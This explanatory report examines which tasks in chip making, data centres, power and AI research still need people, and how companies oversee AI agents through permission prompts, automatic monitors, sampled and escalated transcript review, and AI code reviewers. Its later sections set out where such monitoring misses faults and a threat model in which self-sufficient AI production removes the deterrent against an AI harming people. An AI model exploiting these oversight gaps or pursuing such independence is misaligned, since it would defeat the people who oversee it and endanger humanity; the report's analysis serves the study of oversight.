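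Without maintenance staff the decline would be much faster. As an invented example, suppose a wafer has to pass 500 steps, each with a 99% chance of going through without human help. The chance of the wafer finishing without help is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 61% of wafers finish. Real faults come in clusters, so one broken machine can hold up hundreds of wafers, and one technician can release them all by fixing it. A fab can therefore depend on its technicians even when few of them are on the floor.

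### Lithography machines and their service engineers

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on a chip, and only ASML makes them. According to dnhkng, the light source fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second and hits each twice with a laser to produce a plasma that emits the light. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and employs more than 44,000 people, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It sold 535 systems of all kinds in 2025.

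ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees and "thousands" of machines in fabs, according to its *Customer support*. That works out at between one and five support employees per machine. They include service engineers who repair the machines and specialists who advise on using them. Support runs day and night because a stopped machine can cost the chip maker thousands of euros a minute.

ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the work of one of these engineers, Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines in Chandler, Arizona. He starts at seven in the morning by reading what went wrong over the previous twelve hours and what the night team did about it. He and the first-line engineers, who work nearest the machine, then rank the problems and divide up the work. As a second-line engineer, he handles faults that the first line has not resolved. ASML's job advertisement *Field Service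 Engineer* (2026), for a neighbouring product line, lists installation, qualification, repair and maintenance among the support organisation's duties. It asks for someone who can solve problems independently during planned and unplanned maintenance.

AI already helps with some of this. ASML says its engineers use AI-based diagnostics in the field to make preventive maintenance more efficient. Predictive methods also help it schedule repairs at times that suit the fab. If a program predicts that a part will fail next month, the replacement can be scheduled for a planned stop, but an engineer still has to do it.

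Machines also need people when nothing has broken. During 2025, ASML upgraded EUV systems already in customers' fabs to match the speed of new ones. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, upgrades and maintenance brought in €8.2 billion that year, a quarter of ASML's total sales. This income gives the company a reason to make servicing more efficient and to keep customers dependent on it.

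In January 2026 ASML announced a net cut of about 1,700 jobs. It attributed this to its technology and IT departments having become slow, with too many layers of leadership, and not to AI replacing its engineers. Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reports that the company expected manufacturing and customer support to keep growing.

ASML has spent years preparing for that growth. In 2025 it opened a training centre in Phoenix with 14 classrooms, a cleanroom and several machine modules for practice, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority (2025). The centre teaches new engineers, existing staff and customers. Experienced staff need training too. Teun Dingemans, a physicist who had worked at ASML for 18 years, said of the machines that "you need to keep reinventing yourself" to support customers well.

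A fab would not stop on the day that ASML's engineers left, because customers' staff learn some of the work. But it would lose access to the people who handle the hardest faults, and then to spare parts. About 95% of the systems that ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, because people keep repairing them.

### Packaging and testing

To turn a finished wafer into usable components, machines test the chips electrically, cut the wafer up, mount the good chips on a base that carries their connections, and test them again. This stage has become more elaborate for AI processors. TSMC's CoWoS process, for example, places processor chips next to stacks of fast memory in a single package.

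Packaging started out less automated than the main fab. TSMC says it is extending its manufacturing software from wafer processing to packaging, and has developed a new carrier so that its automated transport can handle the various holders that packaging plants use. People maintain the bonding and testing machines, set them up for new products and investigate failures that the tests cannot explain.

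If they left, the fabs could keep making wafers, but these would pile up because a data centre cannot use a bare processor chip with no memory attached.

### Data centres

Construction crews build data centres. They pour concrete, install transformers and cooling pipes, lift racks into place and connect thousands of cables. Once the building is running, software does much of the minute-to-minute work, such as distributing computing jobs, monitoring temperatures and moving jobs away from failed servers.

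People then find the failed server's rack, pull out the faulty component, fit a new one and check the connections. They also look after pumps, valves, batteries and backup generators. In the newsletter discussion about banning repair robots, Lee observed that few if any robots could replace a failing server. This is a journalist's judgement, which is much weaker evidence than the staff figures from ASML and TSMC.

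A data centre without technicians would probably lose computing power gradually before it stopped. If, for illustration, a tenth of the working processors failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59% of the original number would still work after five years. An AI that could manage with less computing power might therefore not need server technicians urgently. It would still need working cooling and power equipment, since a failed pump or transformer could shut down a whole hall of undamaged servers.

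### Electricity

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). Marciniak argues that the near-term problem is less a global shortage of power than a local shortage of wires and substations. A company can sometimes plan a large power plant faster than a grid operator can build a high-voltage line, which needs permits, land, equipment and lengthy construction.

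Some housing developers in West London, where data centres had clustered along a motorway, learned from 2022 onwards that they might have to wait until 2037 for a grid connection. Marciniak notes that population growth and electrification also added to demand there. Such delays involve people in both of this report's senses. A new power line has to wait for an official's permit because the law requires one, and then for a construction crew because nobody else can put up the towers.

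Once a grid is built, machines run it from second to second. Generators adjust their output automatically as demand changes, and protective switches disconnect a damaged line within a fraction of a second. Operators in control rooms plan ahead and take over when something unusual happens. Line workers find and repair the damage, often in bad weather and a long way from a road. Each unrepaired fault leaves fewer spare routes for power when the next fault occurs.

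Irish regulators now require new data centres to provide generation or storage that matches their maximum demand from the grid. A data centre with its own power plant might survive a grid failure, so it would depend less on line workers. It would still need people to deliver fuel and maintain the generators. Solar panels and batteries would avoid the need for fuel deliveries and require less maintenance, but they also fail eventually.

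### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee imagines every semiconductor worker vanishing while the machines and textbooks remain, to ask how much of a fab's knowledge exists only in people. He has in mind thousands of employees in Taiwan who each know something very narrow, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a certain problem. A textbook covers how plasma etching works in general, but not the fact that the third machine in the row runs hot. dnhkng gives almost exactly this example, in which the morning shift compensates by changing another setting and never records why.

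ASML has had to recover lost knowledge on a small scale. Its PAS 5500 lithography machines date from the early 1990s, and nearly all of them still work. About ten years ago, ASML began a programme to keep them going until at least 2035. It had to deal with obsolete electronics, suppliers that no longer supported their parts, and the loss of knowledge as experienced engineers retired. Its engineers have since recovered old documentation and reverse-engineered components. ASML had to reverse-engineer parts of its own product because it had lost some of what it once knew, which supports Lee. But the machines still run, which shows that capable engineers can reconstruct lost knowledge from what remains. ASML's engineers had years to do this, with working machines to study and colleagues to ask.

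dnhkng offers the gap between TSMC and its South Korean rival Samsung as further evidence. Both buy the same lithography equipment, but the essay puts TSMC's yield on 3-nanometre chips above 90% in 2025 and Samsung's at around 50%, and attributes the difference to accumulated know-how. The figures come from a personal blog and call for caution. The comparison also isn't as clean as it looks, because Samsung chose a new transistor design for its 3-nanometre chips while TSMC kept an older one. Some of the gap may reflect a harder product.

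Training practices are consistent with Lee's argument. TSMC plans its staff development on the principle that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from formal education. Even so, its employees averaged 90 hours of training each in 2025. According to dnhkng, TSMC sent American engineers to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of hands-on practice to prepare them for its Arizona fab.

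Cotra's first reply is that companies will train AI systems on such knowledge because automating the work is profitable. TSMC has begun to turn experience into software by more ordinary means. It gives employees simple programming tools to convert years of manufacturing practice into standard automated procedures, each of which lets machines use a little more of what the workers know.

Lee asked whether replacing fab workers would be as profitable as Cotra assumed. It would save a fab several thousand salaries but would not necessarily make it produce chips much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Clara Collier, who interviewed them both, added that the United States lacks trained people to staff new plants. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable. He also thought the main obstacle might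 be the difficulty of moving Taiwanese know-how to America, which makes that knowledge both more valuable to automate and harder to obtain.

Collier's better objection to this reply is that chip making relies on thousands of components and materials from companies with far less money at stake than TSMC. A manufacturer of polishing pads, for example, may never find it worthwhile to train an AI on its oldest employee's habits. Cotra expects robots and AI systems with very general skills to cover such cases.

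That expectation depends on her other reply, that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the work by trial and error. How well this would work in a fab depends less on intelligence than on how long the experiments take. A new setting for a single step can be tried and measured within hours, but a problem that appears only in the finished chip may take months to detect. An AI that designed better experiments than people do would need fewer rounds, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed in each one.

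### What a humanoid robot would have to do

Much of the remaining work takes place in spaces designed for human bodies, like the inside of an opened chamber, the back of a server rack or the top of a pole. A humanoid robot could in principle do this work without changes to the surroundings. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands. Cotra and Lee agree that these robots are not yet very useful, but disagree about why.

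Lee blames robots' bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. Robots do well at dancing, which people find hard, because it is mostly physics. Picking up a fragile object is harder for them because it requires exactly the right force. A technician who feels for a loose connector behind a panel relies almost entirely on touch.

Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that without sensors that record what a skilled hand feels, nobody can collect the data to train a robot to do the same. She also gave the usual response, that other kinds of sensors might compensate. A self-driving car's cameras are worse than eyes in some ways, but the car also has radar and laser rangefinders. A robot hand might likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared ones.

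Cotra thinks that software limits robots more than hardware does, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, a better AI model could make existing robots useful almost at once, but if Lee is right, they would need new hands first. Cotra would like to know whether a company could build a very good hand for $100 million, since that would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or money. Lee accepts that owners could instead redesign equipment with bigger knobs, so that cheap robots with poor hands could operate it.

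Reliability worries him as much as dexterity. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a robot prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, a person is cheaper. A repair robot that often needs repair also adds to the work it is supposed to take over. In a fab, it would also have to keep particles from its joints away from the wafers.

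His favourite example is the company Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. When he saw them at an American university six years before the conversation, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon, and he suspects that repair costs and thin profits held them back. The campus robots are a poor guide to chip factories, which could afford to pay much more for a robot that worked because an hour of lost production is so expensive.

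Lee expects companies that automate to use simpler machines than humanoids for most jobs. A robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid can do all of it, if a person brings it a box of parts. People would be left with small, scattered, but essential pieces of work. Neither Lee nor Cotra cites a trial of a humanoid robot on fab maintenance or server repair, so both argue from how other technologies developed.

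### Human tasks by stage

| Stage | What people still do | If they left | Evidence on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Mine and refine minerals, make chemicals, run suppliers' plants | Fabs would run until their stocks ran out | Weak: research on working conditions and TSMC's account of its suppliers |
| Chip design | Choose architectures, check designs, approve tape-out | Old designs would stay in production and new ones would stop | Moderate for single tasks such as mask correction, weak for whole designs |
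| Wafer processing | Maintain machines, diagnose lost yield, develop and approve recipes | Output would fall as machines broke down | Strong that transport, scheduling and routine control are automatic, from TSMC and ASML; weak on how often people intervene |
| Lithography machines | Build, install, upgrade and repair them | The hardest faults would go unrepaired, and spare parts would run out | Strong that servicing still needs people: about 10,000 support staff at ASML |
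| Packaging and testing | Set up and maintain machines, investigate failures | Wafers would pile up unfinished | Moderate: TSMC is still extending automation to this stage |
| Data centres | Build halls, replace components, maintain cooling and power | Capacity would shrink, or stop at once if cooling or power failed | Weak: Lee's judgement, with no staffing figures or robot trials |
| Electricity | Build lines and substations, repair faults, supply fuel | Unrepaired faults would build up until supply failed | Weak on labour; Marciniak documents slow construction |

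## What people still do in AI development, and how much of it they can check

Fabs and power grids need people partly because much of the work is physical. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so a company can hand it to AI systems without waiting for better robots. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of this work they had handed over by the summer of 2026. AI wrote most of Anthropic's new code, and researchers at both companies were giving it longer and harder tasks. People still chose the goals, judged the results and decided what to release, but they had far more work to check.

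### Who does what in an AI laboratory

If a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster with its training data in a different order, somebody has to decide that the idea deserves computing time, design a test, write the code, run the training, interpret the results and persuade colleagues to adopt the change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides AI research into much the same six steps: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

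OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves once someone has given them a task, by these steps. Their output grew in every category between January and August 2026. At first they mostly wrote code, but they later did much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

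For the building step, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production software as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% is probably an undercount, because Anthropic cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people. But the measure counts trivial and difficult lines equally, and an engineer still directed and reviewed the work. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

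Claude also runs experiments well when someone else has defined success. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, it gets code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The average speed-up was about threefold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

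A longer project tested how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

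Deciding what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared this suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. With that record, the models are useful to researchers who have gone off course, but using them to replace researchers who are making good choices would be risky.

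### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index meant to track how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it, AI has no part in the work at level AL0 and does large portions of a task under close human direction at AL3. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, work out a solution, test it and put it into use with no human involvement.

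Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The records may also make the AI's share look larger than it is, because an agent logs everything it does, while nobody writes it down when a researcher talks a colleague out of a bad idea over lunch. The rise since February is more informative than the 26% if Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

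The index measures who does the work, but gives little information about who has authority over it. At AL4 a person supervises, which could mean approving each result before it takes effect or glancing at a dashboard once a day. Two companies could therefore have the same score even if only one of them kept a person in the loop.

OpenAI, using a different measure, announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

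OpenAI's agents still often need human help with longer tasks. OpenAI looked at tasks its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months and grouped them by how long a person would take to do them. More than half of those in the four-to-eight-hour group had involved at least one human intervention, so a success rate alone would make the agents look more independent than they were. The published figure does not distinguish small interventions, such as correcting a file name, from large ones, such as an hour of explanation. Another AI system decided which tasks counted as successes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

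By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. This figure measures only how long agents run, so six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent solving the problem. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

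### Research questions without an automatic score

The most impressive results so far come from tasks that a computer can mark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended questions, whose answers a computer can't mark. They worked with two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. An agent received each paper's central question, without the paper or its findings, and had to write its own paper. The teams then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

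One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to Claude Opus 4.8, rented processors and the open web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and typeset the finished papers. The organisers had to fix one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. They also gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their drafts more clearly. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors, so the engineering went better than most of them expected.

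The authors nonetheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

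Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be a quirk of one model. They planned further tests with newer models, which may do better.

Anthropic's answer to this kind of evidence is that AI rarely advances through brilliant new ideas. It says researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is already good at this. It also argues that even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, each researcher could steer far more work than before. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions.

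The two positions are compatible, and they suggest where AI research still depends on human labour. If every researcher at an AI company left, its agents might keep improving anything that had a score, but on present evidence they would be poor at deciding what to score and at noticing that a line of work had failed. By contrast, people decide whether to release a model because the company wants them to. The company could instead let software release any model that passed a fixed set of tests, just as a fab could stop requiring an engineer's signature on recipe changes.

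### Why human review becomes the bottleneck

Grading the two papers required experts who knew the questions thoroughly. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two because, they say, such grading takes days. Anthropic reports a similar problem in ordinary engineering, where human code review became a bottleneck as its staff began to produce more code. If engineers merge eight times as much code and total review hours stay the same, reviewers have an eighth as much time for each line.

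The effect follows from simple arithmetic, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and people keep doing 20 days of that work themselves because they want to choose the goal, read the results and approve the outcome. AI does the other 80 days' work 100 times faster, in 0.8 days. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it has become about 4.8 times as fast, not 100 times. In general, if a share h of the original time stays human and the rest runs s times faster, then

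overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

With s = 100 and h = 20%, this gives 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. If human work still takes only 5% of the original time, it gives 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17. Faster AI can never push the result above 1/h, which is 5 in the first case and 20 in the second. If a project still includes 20 days of human work, making the AI ten times faster again would save less than a day, while halving the human work would save ten days.

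The same arithmetic shows how dropping human review becomes more tempting. The table compares the length of the 100-day project with and without the 20 days of human work.

| Speed of AI on its share | With human work | Without human work | Gain from dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 100 days | 80 days | 1.25 times as fast |
| 10 times faster | 28 days | 8 days | 3.5 times as fast |
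| 100 times faster | 20.8 days | 0.8 days | 26 times as fast |

The reviewers take 20 days in every row, but the rest of the work speeds up, so by the last row the company spends 96% of the project waiting for them. Each improvement in AI therefore increases the share of project time taken up by required human review, even if the rule requiring it never changes.

Real projects depart from the formula in several ways. Agents can start a second project while people review the first. The delay for any one project then matters less, but the reviewers' capacity still limits how many projects the company can finish in a month. The human share can grow because code that nobody on the team wrote takes longer to understand, or it can shrink if AI prepares good summaries. OpenAI names computing power as another limit on progress. A three-week training run takes the same time whether a person or an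 AI launches it.

The most thorough outside attempt to measure the overall speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from METR, where Cotra works, spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but this estimate is also very uncertain. Staff told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

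Individual employees reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. One would expect some gap between 12 and 2 if reviews, meetings and training runs did not speed up along with everything else. But the 12 is also unreliable. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised another staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. Anthropic itself expected that the fourfold gain 130 employees had estimated in March was too high.

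Outsiders can hardly check METR's estimate. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes the work harder for others to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster. Outside review of AI development thus depends on one small team's judgement of documents that the public cannot see.

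### Asking permission for every action

The most direct way to keep a person in the loop is to make an agent ask before it acts. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for approval before it edits a file or runs tests. Users who tire of this can switch on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions between people and agents to see how much freedom people allow. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with more than 750 used it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

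As people gain experience, they seem to move from approving the AI's actions (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). Anthropic interprets this as a sign that these users have learned where their attention is useful. If so, the change may be an improvement, since Baum and Laux think a well-prepared watcher can protect better than someone who approves actions with little thought.

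Fatigue could also explain the figures. They count interruptions, not how many mistakes people missed, and people who have used a product 750 times probably trusted it more than most from the start. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, could affect both groups. A better test would hide harmful requests among harmless ones and count how many people approve them after 10, 100 and 1,000 requests.

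At the scale of an AI company, people cannot approve every action that AI agents take. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. If a person needed five seconds to approve each one, the work would take about 1.4 million hours, or a month of full-time work for roughly 8,700 people. Nobody approving an action every five seconds for a month would understand what they were approving, so their oversight would be nominal.

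Anthropic instead uses an automatic monitor for this. It examines every action by these agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. In Baum and Laux's terms, the process has a gate, but no person operates it. People exercise anticipatory control when they decide what the monitor should block, and asynchronous control when they look at records afterwards.

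### Sampling, escalation and AI reviewers

Reviewers who cannot read every transcript of what AI agents did can read a random sample. If they read 1,000 transcripts and find no serious fault, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of all transcripts contain one, because a fault rate of 0.3% would leave all 1,000 clean only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). Random samples let reviewers track with little effort whether a common problem is getting better or worse, and nobody can keep a transcript out of the sample by knowing what the reviewers look for.

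Sampling works badly for rare disasters. Mint reports that a second set of Anthropic's monitoring software, which reads transcripts after the event, flags about 100,000 a week. Business Today puts the share flagged at one or two in every 1,000. Together these figures imply roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A fault rate just under 0.3% would then mean 150,000 to 300,000 faulty transcripts every week, yet a sample of 1,000 could contain none of them. Sampling also happens after the event, so it can lead to a correction but cannot prevent the harm.

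Escalation by risk directs people's attention to the worst cases. Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, and further automated review passes about 50 of them to people. With so few, reviewers have time to read each one properly and ask the team what the agent was supposed to be doing, but they see only about one in every one or two million of all transcripts.

Human review then depends on how well the software ranks cases. Reviewers who see only escalated cases never see the dangerous ones that the software rated harmless, so they cannot tell how often that happens. Counts of flagged transcripts and blocked decisions also leave out these misses. A company could estimate them by also sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged transcripts. It could also plant faults and count how many reach a person.

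Rules that sort actions by risk in advance have a similar gap. A company might require a signature before an agent changes a training run but let it alter minor settings freely. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to one obscure debugging option, which a risk rule would probably have classed as trivial. Such rules can also miss harm that builds up from many small actions by different agents, each of which looks harmless. Anthropic says its monitoring is designed to catch such patterns, but it's hard to tell from the number of alarms how well it does.

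The third answer is to let AI do the reviewing. At Anthropic, Claude automatically checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can be merged. The company tested this tool on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught roughly a third of them. That is a real improvement, because those bugs had all got past skilled engineers, but the rest would still have reached users. The test also didn't count false alarms, which take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save engineers.

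A second check helps most when it misses different faults from the first. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of faults and a human reviewer misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 2% of faults get past both. If the human misses everything the AI misses, 10% get past both, so the human review adds nothing. When Claude writes code and another copy of Claude reviews it, both may well miss the same faults, because they learned from much the same data. A person who reads the AI's review before looking at the code may also miss those faults.

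Kirgis and colleagues saw AI review fail in another way. Their agents sent drafts to a separate AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. In about fifteen rounds, the separate reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as that the examples were hand-picked. But it listed these fatal flaws among dozens of small ones, and the agents treated them all alike, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

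The experiment cannot establish that AI can already judge research better than it can do research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard of comparison. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and the conference would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had repeated the process. AI reviewers don't have to be perfect to match human committees. The original authors did better than an ordinary committee could because they had spent months on the same question, and an AI company cannot find such a person for every experiment its agents run.

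Engineers who stop writing code and only review it may also lose track of how their own systems work. Anthropic quotes an employee who says that on good days everything is automated and works better than they ever could. On other days, when the company most needs someone who can step in, everything breaks and the employee realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

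## When AI production could run without people

Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, but Anthropic would probably stop improving its models if all its researchers left. The share of work that machines do is therefore a poor guide to when people will stop being necessary. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how much output an industry would lose if nobody could work in it. Every major industry would still lose 100% of its output. For example, if people could no longer do farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and everyone would starve.

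She names three thresholds on the way down from 100%:

- Adequacy is the first point at which machines can produce anything at all by themselves, however badly.
- Parity is the first point at which an industry would lose more by removing its machines than by removing its people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would raise output, as it already does in chess.

Let H be the percentage of output that an industry would lose without people, and M the percentage it would lose without machines. Adequacy then means H < 100%, parity means H < M, and the third condition, H < 0, means that the industry would produce more without people. On modern farms H is 100%, and Cotra thinks M is probably well over 90%. The two add up to more than 100% because modern farming needs both tractors and drivers. So an industry can rely heavily on machines and still be far from adequacy. Because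 M can't exceed 100%, an industry can't reach parity before adequacy.

In AI research, adequacy would mean that agents kept improving AI after every researcher and engineer had left. Cotra thinks today's agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She isn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. No company is likely to test this, because none would hand its research to agents that were only just adequate.

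Parity is further off. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up, removing the AI would cut the pace from 2 to about 1.2, a loss of 40%, while removing the people would presumably reduce it to almost nothing. Both of METR's figures are very uncertain, but they would have to be badly wrong for Anthropic to be at parity. Cotra sets the bar for fully automated AI research somewhat beyond parity, at the point where the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she calls arbitrary.

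AI production, from chips to power plants, would count as adequate if machines could keep some of it going without people. To be self-sufficient, the machines must also be able to replace themselves and expand. An unstaffed fab might make chips for months and still eventually stop because nothing could rebuild its lithography machines. At the stage called supremacy, Cotra thinks people would be "worse than useless" for almost any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, such as mining ore or launching a spacecraft.

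An employer has a reason to keep people until supremacy, because they still add to output. For an AI system that might want people gone, the deterrent against killing them ends earlier, when AI production can sustain itself without them. Between these two thresholds, people could have useful, well-paid jobs that no longer protected them from such a system.

### Why research may cross first

Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy at AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. At parity, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. She thinks they would produce systems that need far less data than today's to learn a new skill, such as controlling a robot, running a mine or making chips. Production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

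*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by the research organisation Forethought on how fast physical production could grow, gives three further reasons for expecting mental work to be automated before physical work. First, AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical production. Second, office work produces documents and screen recordings that AI can learn from, whereas data about physical tasks is expensive to collect. Third, a company can run millions of copies of a model as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

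Forecasts for the research side have recently moved earlier. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, tracks an "automated coder", a system so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. This is close to parity for coding alone. Kokotajlo used to think that such a system would have to complete coding tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the required task length to one year.

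Cotra's intervals add up to research supremacy in about 2031, so production would have to follow within roughly five years for her ten-year forecast to hold. This second interval is much harder to support with evidence, because benchmarks can measure whether agents are getting better at coding but give little indication of whether a system that excels at research will quickly learn to repair a pump.

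### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing and evolving for centuries. She noted that many people who say AGI already exists would find this view crazy. Lee puts the chance of a self-sufficient AI population within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

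Neither Cotra nor Lee derived these numbers from a model. Cotra extrapolates from the rapid progress of AI and from companies' efforts to automate physical and mental work at the same time. Lee extrapolates from years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which took much longer to spread than their early demonstrations suggested. They disagree mainly about how quickly industry would install robots and whether AI could do without them.

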